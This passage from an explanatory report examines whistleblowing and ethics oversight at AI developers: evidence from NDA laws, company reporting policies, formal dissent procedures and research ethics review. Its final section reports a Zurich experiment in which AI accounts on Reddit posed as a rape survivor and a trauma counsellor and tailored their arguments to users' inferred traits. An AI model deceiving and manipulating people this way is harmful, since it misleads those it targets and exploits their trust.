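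Only 1.9% of the reviews in the working paper mentioned harassment, so a 24% increase means four or five more mentions per thousand reviews. The change in how often reviewers hid their job titles was larger in absolute terms. About 16% of reviews with one to three stars concealed the writer's job title, and the laws lowered that share by 3.6 percentage points, or 23%.

In the 2022 version, Sockin and colleagues also looked at complaints to federal agencies. Sexual-harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law, rose by 26%. They rose by 33% for men and 16% for women, though the women's figure was too uncertain to distinguish from no change, perhaps because women's complaints had already risen the year before. These data don't identify the industry, so the researchers could compare only states. Workplace inspections that began with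 a safety complaint rose by an estimated 43%, but this figure was also too uncertain to distinguish from no change, and workers had new reasons to complain at the time because of Covid.

### How firm the Glassdoor result is

The working paper's 5% figure depends on an extrapolation, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The figure is the estimated effect of going from an industry where no workers have an NDA to one where 60% do, but every industry in the data had at least 41%. Between construction and professional services, the industries at the two extremes, the same estimate implies a difference of about 0.08 stars, or a little over 2% of the average rating.

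Three states are also a small sample for judging the effect of a law. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers assigned the three start dates to randomly chosen states and repeated the analysis 500 times. In about 5% of these repetitions, the fall was larger than the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than millions of reviews might suggest.

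The researchers addressed several other explanations. Ratings in the three states dipped after the Harvey Weinstein scandal in October 2017, but the dip faded before the laws took effect. Newspapers wrote more about NDAs around the time the laws passed, and controlling for two years of this coverage reduced the ratings effect by 20% and the job-title effect by 27%. Publicity seems to explain part of both effects, possibly because workers learned from it what they were now free to say.

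Ratings fell clearly in California and Illinois but not in New Jersey, which had the narrowest law. Mark Gough, a professor of employment relations at Penn State, studied the New Jersey law and found that few people on either side of workplace disputes knew about it, Legal Dive reports. Its main effect was that employers' lawyers became more likely to recommend non-disparagement clauses instead of NDAs. Workers who don't know about the law can't be reassured by it, and it may do little for those whose employer has switched to a different clause.

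### Press coverage and safety complaints

Speaking to a reporter is riskier than posting a review, and the information may reach more people. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) applied the before-and-after comparison to 2,293 listed US companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared the change in the number of business-press articles about companies headquartered in the same three states with the change for companies based elsewhere.

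The average company had 3.9 articles per quarter, and the laws added about 0.24, or roughly one extra article a year. The increase came from non-financial news, particularly about legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime. Financial coverage, including earnings, and the number of press releases didn't change, so a general surge of interest in Californian companies is a less likely explanation. Articles also became slightly more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to the negative ones, which suggests that those articles contained information that was new to investors.

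Evidence that employees were the source is weaker. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for signs that a reporter had spoken to an employee or an unnamed source. Articles with such signs increased by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one more per company every 17 years. The count probably misses many conversations that reporters never mention, but it also includes articles that cite "people familiar with the matter", who may not be employees.

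In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang study a situation closer to that of an engineer who wants to report a danger. They found that inspections prompted by whistleblowers and reported safety violations both rose at facilities in states that restricted NDAs, with a larger rise in industries that use NDAs heavily. Injuries then fell at the facilities that had these inspections, so at least some of the complaints seem to have led to repairs or safer practices.

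An unwelcome side effect was that, after inspections in the states with new laws, injuries rose at the inspected companies' facilities in other states. The companies might have moved risky work to states where workers were less free to complain, or cut safety spending there, but the injury figures alone can't show which.

### How employers responded

More complaints don't necessarily mean better workplaces. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined laws that 13 states passed between 2018 and 2020. They compared a company's sites in those states with its sites elsewhere, which removes the effects of company-wide changes, such as a new chief executive. They also compared sites in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border.

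Sites under the new laws filled vacancies faster and lost fewer staff. Data on injuries, safety violations and working hours also suggested better conditions. deHaan and colleagues argue that when NDAs are common, job seekers can't learn much from the absence of complaints, so even a good employer gains little from improving. A single company can't easily fix this by dropping its own NDAs, because it would face criticism that its rivals still avoided. A law that restricts every employer's NDAs removes that disadvantage.

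The side effect that Cheng and colleagues found is a problem for this design, though. If the new laws made a company's sites in other states more dangerous, comparing the two groups would exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a company has two sites with equal numbers of workers, and injuries fall by 5 per thousand workers at the site covered by the new law but rise by 3 per thousand at the other. The comparison would show an improvement of 8 per thousand, but injuries across the company would have fallen by only 1 per thousand.

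*The Costs of Hidden Workplace Harassment* (Karimli, 2024) found that innovation rose at companies with a history of harassment after the laws changed, though companies that used NDAs may have feared that more openness would reduce it. The laws let employers keep their trade secrets, so this finding doesn't show how disclosing technical information affects innovation.

*Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses LinkedIn employment histories to follow more than 50,000 US start-ups with venture capital from 2014 to 2022. Fourteen states weakened NDAs covering harassment during that time. Start-ups in those states hired about 8% fewer women than start-ups in other states, with the largest falls among junior women and at small or mostly male companies.

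Chen and colleagues think that once women could speak publicly about harassment, employers saw them as a greater legal risk. The pay gap between men and women didn't narrow, as it probably would have if start-ups had needed to pay more to attract reluctant women. The same start-ups hired no fewer women outside their home state. They promoted more women and lost more male managers, many of whom moved to worse-paid jobs, so some companies may have removed harassers. The start-ups were also less likely to raise new venture capital.

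The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that California's STAND Act, which restricts secret settlements in sexual assault and harassment cases, did not cause the dramatic harms to victims that critics of limits on secrecy had predicted. Survivors silenced by settlements described isolation, trouble finding work and fear that the agreement would be enforced against them. Counts of reviews and inspections do not measure this kind of harm.

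### What the comparisons cannot separate

The three state laws in the Glassdoor study narrowed NDAs and banned retaliation against workers who used their new freedom. New Jersey also made anyone who tried to enforce a forbidden clause liable for legal fees. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of these provisions, since a worker might have spoken because the NDA no longer applied, because punishment had become riskier for the employer, or both.

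They also don't measure the total amount of silence. The laws left NDAs in force for most subjects, and many workers probably didn't know about the change, so some people who wanted to speak would still have kept quiet. An increase in complaints could also reflect more misconduct rather than more reporting. Sockin and colleagues consider that unlikely because employers have less reason to tolerate misconduct when they can't hide it.

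The studies use different data, but they are not fully independent because most rely on overlapping state laws that took effect between 2018 and 2020, when the #MeToo movement and then the pandemic were changing what workers complained about. An unnoticed difference between California and other states could bias several studies in the same direction.

A Glassdoor review is also a poor stand-in for a safety report. It takes a few minutes, usually needs no evidence and is anonymous. Even so, more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote a review, mostly without success. On its form, Glassdoor asks reviewers not to post trade secrets or confidential information, which would exclude the chatbot engineer's test results. The engineer could post that managers ignore safety concerns, but that would give a regulator little to act on.

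### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that the laws cover harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct at work, not the dangers of a product. The studies show that people become more willing to speak when the law clearly protects what they want to say. It remains unclear what would happen if a law protected warnings about a lawful but risky model, where even colleagues may disagree about whether there is a problem.

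NDAs may matter more at AI developers than at the average company, because the Glassdoor effect was stronger in industries with more NDAs and AI start-ups probably use them for nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues note that the US venture-capital industry's model investment terms call for every founder, employee and consultant to sign one.

AI employees can also have far more to lose. Few Glassdoor reviewers probably risked losing anything close to the value of Kokotajlo's equity, and in the model a larger possible loss leads to more silence. But a law that voids an NDA and still lets the company block share sales would remove only part of that loss, so it could affect AI staff less than it affects workers who feared only a lawsuit.

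People on small teams may also stay quiet because they are easier to identify. Holstead and colleagues found that companies with large workforces accounted for the increase in non-financial news, at about 0.56 extra articles per quarter, while companies with fewer employees showed no clear change. They suggest that an employer finds it harder to identify a source when many people know the same thing. The Glassdoor estimates showed larger effects at smaller employers, but the difference was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Both patterns could be real, because hundreds of people can complain about a bad manager without revealing who they are, while a leaked test result may point to a handful.

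If only six people have seen the chatbot's results and a news story quotes those results, the company has only six suspects, even if it employs thousands. Narrowing the engineer's NDA wouldn't change that. Companies might also adapt, as the start-ups apparently did when they hired fewer women. An AI developer that expected its safety staff to speak publicly could hire fewer of them or show them less. This is speculation, but it is a reason to track hiring and access after any new law, as well as the number of reports.

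Measuring such a law's effect on AI developers would be difficult. Most of the leading US developers are based in California, so a Californian law leaves few similar companies elsewhere for comparison. Researchers might instead compare former OpenAI employees whose 2024 releases left them free to criticise the company with those who weren't free to do so, but few people have publicly confirmed that they received a release.

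## Raising a concern inside the company

Even if a new law let the chatbot engineer talk to the press, the engineer would probably raise the concern with someone at work first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2021 SEC report that found three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to resolve the problem internally. In its own collection of technology cases, AIWI found that people usually went outside the company only after the internal route had failed. Starting inside makes sense when time is short, because a manager can change a chatbot within days and may know something the engineer doesn't.

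### Who hears the concern and who can act on it

The arrangements below are common, but companies differ.

| Route | Who learns the reporter's name | Who looks into the concern | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team discussion | Everyone present | The team itself | Usually only to recommend a delay |
| Manager | The manager and anyone the manager consults | The manager, or a specialist | Depends on the manager's seniority |
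| Anonymous hotline | Nobody, unless the details give it away | Usually the compliance office | None, but staff there can pass the concern up |
| Compliance or legal office | The people handling the case | That office, with technical experts | Usually none |
| Board committee | Its members and advisers | The committee, or outsiders it hires | Potentially decisive, if the board has given it that power |

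An engineer who reports a concern through a hotline may still be identifiable, even if the hotline withholds their name, when only a handful of people have seen the test results. Presenting the results at a larger meeting first would let more people see them, but it would also reveal who ran the test.

Reporting a concern to the legal office has a different drawback. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) repeats a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass reports to the government.

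The person who receives a report often can't stop a launch. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, a separate internal body. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

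Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. That officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Someone who reports a violation can therefore reach a person with power over these decisions, but the officer may be reviewing their own decision. Anthropic now promises a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and sends complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one board member.

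These bodies deal mainly with the most powerful models. For an ordinary product like the health chatbot, the person who can delay the launch may be a product executive whom no reporting policy mentions. The engineer should find out who approves the launch before deciding where to raise the concern.

### How teams discuss ethical concerns

A team discussion is the easiest place to raise a concern, but the concern can go unaddressed there even if no one rejects it. In *Power and Play* (2024), David Widder and colleagues studied what they call "license to critique", a person's freedom to raise objections in a group. They recruited three corporate teams and one activist team to play a game designed to start a broad conversation about AI ethics, then interviewed the players individually about how the game compared with their normal meetings.

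In optimistic workplaces, colleagues often saw criticism as too negative. Teams also narrowed what counted as their problem by cutting off talk of unusual cases when time was short, preferring issues with a technical solution, or leaving ethics to people in other roles. Players considered whether their manager was present and what teammates thought about such topics. Players' own age, gender and experience affected how credible their objections seemed.

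Four teams are too few to show how common these patterns are, but they are easy to imagine in the chatbot meeting. Most users of a health chatbot probably ask about minor complaints, so someone could call heart attacks an unusual case. The engineer would then need to explain that a rare error can still be the most serious.

Getting colleagues to recognise a problem may not be enough to resolve it. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents and in many kinds of organisation. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives held people back, and even those in relatively secure positions often couldn't resolve their concerns. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*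 (2026) reports a similar result from interviews in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily spotted inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority or support to act.

A checklist can help by making such questions a routine part of the job. Michael Madaio and colleagues developed one for AI fairness with 48 practitioners and described it in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They found that a checklist could formalize informal efforts and give more influence to individuals who were already pushing for fairness. If the chatbot's launch checklist required a comparison of errors for men and women, the 18-point gap would be treated as a failed check rather than one engineer's complaint.

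The practitioners' enthusiasm for checklists had limits, since a team under pressure can tick boxes without thinking. A checklist can also make concerns that aren't on it seem irrelevant, which is partly why Widder and colleagues tried an open-ended game. They concluded that the game was unlikely to change products directly but might help people find colleagues who shared their concerns.

### Writing the report

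A good internal report lets a busy person check the finding quickly and makes the decision hard to put off. The chatbot engineer could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the result.** Ask a colleague to repeat the test with matched cases, in which only the patient's sex changes. If the gap remains, the chatbot is treating identical symptoms differently. If it disappears, the wording of the original cases probably caused it. That would not settle the matter, because real women may describe their symptoms in the same vaguer words.
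2. **Put the facts on one page.** At the rates in the test, the chatbot would fail 300 of every 1,000 women with heart-attack symptoms, compared with 120 of every 1,000 men. The page should also give the margin of error and any weakness in the test.
3. **Ask for a specific decision.** The engineer could propose a delay, or a temporary rule that sends anyone with possible heart-attack symptoms to emergency care. The rule would send some people to hospital unnecessarily, but it gives the manager an alternative to missing the launch date.
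4. **Set a date for an answer.** The launch is 42 days away. A company that promises an update within 30 days could wait until 12 days before the launch, and one that allows 90 days for an outcome could answer 48 days after it.
5. **Send it to someone who can decide.** The manager is the natural first choice unless the manager is part of the problem. If a week passes without a clear answer, the same page can go to the compliance office and to whoever approves the launch.
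6. **Keep a record.** Note who received the report, when, and what they replied, and keep the notes with the test files on company systems.

The engineer's report should describe the product's behaviour and leave out guesses about colleagues' motives. If the company decides to launch anyway, the engineer can ask for the decision and its reasons in writing, because a manager who has to sign them may look at the numbers again.

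AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even internally. A company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, and some US protections apply only after a person has also reported to a government agency.

### Which developers have published their policies

Before relying on a company's internal channel, employees need to know how it works, and outsiders can judge it only if the company makes its policy public. AIWI sorts companies into three levels of transparency:

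- At Level 0, the company discloses little more than the existence of a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate.
- At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects, what they can report, who investigates and how long that takes.
- At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and surveys of staff trust.

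The levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on nine developers in June 2026, those two were still the only ones with a public policy. The institute also rates the quality of each company's whistleblowing arrangements out of 10. The table compares its latest ratings with those in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

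| Company | What outsiders could read by June 2026 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its catastrophic-risk rules | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that protections exist | 1.0 | 1.0 |
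| Alibaba | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy and anonymous channel exist | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is only partial. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a concern about a chatbot that refers too few women with heart-attack symptoms for medical care would probably fall outside it. Anthropic has another policy for violations of law and company rules, but only its staff can read it.

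None of the developers that AIWI assessed has reached Level 2. Anthropic came closest. It promised to monitor its system and review it internally and externally, and its board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. Asking companies to publish results is reasonable, since AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

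OpenAI's first policy was three pages long. Transformer criticised it for giving few details of how it protected staff and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute. AIWI sent OpenAI similar objections, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) published in January at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company.

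The new policy separates misconduct from what OpenAI calls "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI policies. For these reports OpenAI aims to:

1. acknowledge the report within two business days;
2. assign it to an investigation team with no conflict of interest;
3. gather documents and interview the people involved;
4. decide whether anyone broke a law or policy, and agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager;
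5. update the reporter within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

In cases such as harassment or retaliation, the company may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation.

OpenAI has a looser process for safety concerns. It encourages staff to raise them in ordinary discussions first, but staff can go to the compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line at any time. The team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI writes that this review is "not considered a formal investigation", and the policy sets no deadline for it.

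If the chatbot engineer worked at OpenAI, the 18-point gap would clearly qualify as a safety concern, because the policy lists biased outputs that could cause harm as an example. But the reviewers would mainly ask whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. They could find that the launch team knew about the gap, discussed it properly and chose to go ahead, in which case the review would end with the chatbot unchanged.

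OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this approach. Safety questions often depend on technical context and judgement, so people can disagree without anyone having broken a rule. A compliance officer may also be less able than the launch team to decide how accurate a medical chatbot needs to be. But an employee who thinks the decision-makers are wrong can only get a check on whether they followed procedure, and has no right to a second opinion on the decision itself.

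AIWI found other gaps in the January policy. It contains no appeal process, and AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is from executives. The policy also doesn't mention the monthly progress updates that California law requires in some safety cases. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees can't be sure from the document.

OpenAI asks contractors to report concerns about misconduct to their own employer first if the misconduct doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency.

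### How to judge a policy

The Future of Life Institute's score combines 29 items in five groups, covering reporting channels, protection, investigations, oversight of the system and AI safety. The institute uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and gives zero where it has no information. DeepSeek's 0.0 therefore reflects a lack of information about its arrangements, which could be better or worse than xAI's. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the questionnaire, which it had not done in the previous round, so the rise may reflect fuller disclosure as much as better arrangements.

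Small differences between the companies' ratings mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. A score of 10 on this item alone would raise OpenAI's overall rating from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI lists the lack of a separate process for them as a gap. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member, but its policy doesn't include one in its list of places to report.

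Google's contracts include lifetime clauses, but in July the company still scored 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements can't block safety reports. The institute warned that Meta had undermined its own policies by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir.

Someone choosing a route will learn more from a few relevant items than from the total. The chatbot engineer could ask:

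- **Does the policy cover dangers that may be legal?** In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs did. xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations.
- **When must the company reply?** OpenAI got full marks for its deadlines and Anthropic got zero, but OpenAI's deadlines appear only in its misconduct process.
- **Can the reporter appeal?** Google DeepMind scored 5 out of 10 on this item, and every other company scored zero.
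- **Does anyone check that the system works?** All nine companies scored zero for measuring its effectiveness and for independent certification.

None of the 29 items covers whether the person handling a report can stop a launch. That may matter more to an engineer with six weeks than anything the institute measures.

### Whether employees trust internal channels

A well-written reporting policy doesn't help employees who don't know about it or are afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share didn't know or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One person expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to a former insider,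 managers automatically found out when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing, so even learning how the system worked could attract attention.

AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity. Its survey with Coventry University, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, could provide better evidence. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and how each company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans a report but has not yet published results.

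Even then, the answers will come from volunteers, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. It plans to exclude impostors without identifying anyone by asking questions that only insiders could answer and looking for suspicious completion patterns. The Future of Life Institute suggests a simpler test that companies could run themselves, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

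Employees have some reason to fear retaliation for raising concerns internally. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of SEC-documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers report internally first, retaliation would be about six times as likely for them as for people who go straight outside the company. The comparison is shaky because the three-quarters figure covers only people who won SEC awards. Part of any difference would also be unavoidable, since a company can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

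Being senior may do little to reassure employees who want to raise a concern. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections played no part and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### What internal-report data show

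The largest study of internal reporting, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and fewer, smaller government fines. This is evidence against the worry companies might have that encouraging reports will create trouble for them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies for the study. In a 2018 article on the research, they reported that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between companies, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

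One explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both earn more trust from their staff and break fewer laws, in which case the reports would be more a sign of good management than a cause of fewer lawsuits. The data can't fully separate these explanations. They also predate the current AI boom and cover companies of all kinds, so they offer little evidence about disputes over whether a model is safe to release.

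An AI developer that received 200 internal reports last year may have a healthier reporting channel than a similar company that received five, because employees may report more when they trust the channel. Publishing only the total could make a company look bad for having earned that trust, which is a reason to publish the outcomes of reports as well.

### Formal dissent outside AI

Some organisations give employees a way to dispute a decision without accusing anyone of misconduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two such procedures for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can file a non-concurrence, and managers must respond in writing before finalising the decision. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel, including someone chosen from a list the employee proposed, then examines the dispute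 and reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision that the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the second procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until the agency could show that the plant's equipment would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC maintained that the plant was safe and rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, but it took over a year, and the chatbot would have been on sale for most of a review that long.

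The NRC forbids retaliation against employees who use these procedures, but some have said in the agency's own staff surveys and reviews that dissent harmed their careers. These accounts don't show how often retaliation happened, since careers stall for many reasons, but colleagues who hear them may decide not to file.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel has a similar weakness, because its rules against reprisals are less convincing when the leadership publicly invites dissenters to leave. Since 1971, diplomats have been able to use the channel to send policy objections to senior officials, who must reply. In January 2017 about 1,000 staff backed a message opposing President Trump's travel ban. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go".

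For a decision due in six weeks, non-concurrence is a better model than a year-long review. It could usefully be combined with a practice from NASA, the US space agency, where people who can't settle a serious technical disagreement jointly write down the facts they accept and the points they dispute, and send the document to the next level of management. The chatbot engineer and the manager could probably agree on the test figures, but not on whether the test was fair or whether a later update would be soon enough. If the company attached that document to the launch approval, the executive who signed it could not later claim to be unaware of the gap.

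## Getting ethics review where no law requires it

The chatbot engineer's record of agreed facts and disputed points would have more influence if someone outside the launch team had to read it. In university and hospital research, an institutional review board (IRB) provides that outside review. Congress required these boards in 1974, after journalists revealed that US health officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study. Most commercial AI products don't have to go through this kind of review.

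### How an IRB works

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members can't review a project in which they have a conflict of interest.

Before a study starts, the board asks:

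- Have the researchers kept the risks to participants as low as a sound design allows?
- Are the remaining risks reasonable, given the benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge?
- Is the choice of participants fair, with extra care for people who are easy to pressure, such as children and prisoners?
- Will participants give informed consent, or does the study qualify for a waiver?
- Will the researchers watch for harm and protect personal data?

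The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they can't overrule a refusal. A single experienced reviewer can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full board can refuse one.

The board's power continues after the study begins. Researchers need its approval to change their methods, except to remove an immediate danger, and it can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. It must also have written procedures for reporting unexpected problems promptly. A research assistant who sees participants being hurt can therefore report it to people who have the power to stop the study.

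### Why most product tests fall outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company testing its own product with its own money. Since the 1970s, commentators and advisory bodies have called for the rules to cover all research on people. According to the National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014), those calls have generally failed because the government's authority rests on Congress's power to attach conditions to federal spending.

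The Common Rule's definition of research excludes many of the remaining tests because it covers only systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that shows two versions of a chatbot to different users can say it only wants to know which version to sell. If it designed the same test to learn how people respond to medical advice in general, the test would look much more like research.

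Some laws require ethics review even for privately funded research. The Food and Drug Administration requires IRB review for clinical studies of medical devices, and some health software counts as a device. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on people in the state. A company with a health chatbot should check both before assuming its tests need no review.

Even a normal IRB might not help the chatbot engineer. The engineer's test used written cases, so it put no patients at risk. The risk to users begins at launch, and under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could therefore approve the test without reviewing how the chatbot will affect its future users.

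As a result, the engineer can't insist that an independent group look at the figures. Users are in an even weaker position, because they can't refuse to take part in a test they don't know about, and they usually have to accept the terms of service to use the product.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left certain posts out of the News Feeds of 689,003 people to learn whether emotions spread between users. It showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, and left out posts at random for comparison groups. Each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user.

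Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published the results in PNAS in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. These effects are tiny, and word counts only roughly measure how people felt. But Facebook couldn't have known beforehand that they would be small, and some of the people whose feeds it changed were probably already unhappy.

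The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes later reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell's institutional review board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes, so the university's involvement did not lead to an ethics review.

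After an outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that its methods might not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, explained in *Research at Facebook* that studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel bad, and the company wanted to know whether that was true. He conceded that Facebook should have considered methods other than an experiment and that a wider, more senior group should have reviewed the plan. He announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams to review studies of particular groups or of personal subjects such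 as emotions.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the system worked two years later. Every proposal went to a research lead, an expert in the field with ethics training, who could quickly approve a routine test such as a change to a button's colour. The lead sent sensitive proposals to a group of five, and work began only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the risks.

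This formally gave each of the five a veto, which is more power than an IRB member has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* describes the group as five employees, so it had no outside member. The benefits they weighed included benefits to Facebook. The system also depended on the research lead recognising a sensitive proposal, so an objection to a test the lead had already approved might never reach the group.

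### A review that failed in Zurich

Facebook's experiment had no outside review, but a university ethics committee did review plans for an AI experiment on Reddit and still didn't prevent the deception that followed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts. In 42.9% of the comments, the bot claimed an identity or a personal experience. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor.

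The researchers used a separate AI model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

A University of Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead on a forum that bans undisclosed bots. The university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding".

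*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reports that the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The university may have had little control over them by then. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. This account is hard to reconcile with the moderators' report that the principal investigator received a formal warning.

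In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. They believed the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

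In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, described how the study should have been reviewed. She would have asked whether its risks exceeded those of daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified waiving consent. Researchers would have had to tell participants about the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required permission from the moderators, who say they would have refused.

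Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist. Any committee reviewing AI faces this serious difficulty, because it must approve a study before the system has written its material. A committee that could read samples during the study and suspend it might have caught the false identities.

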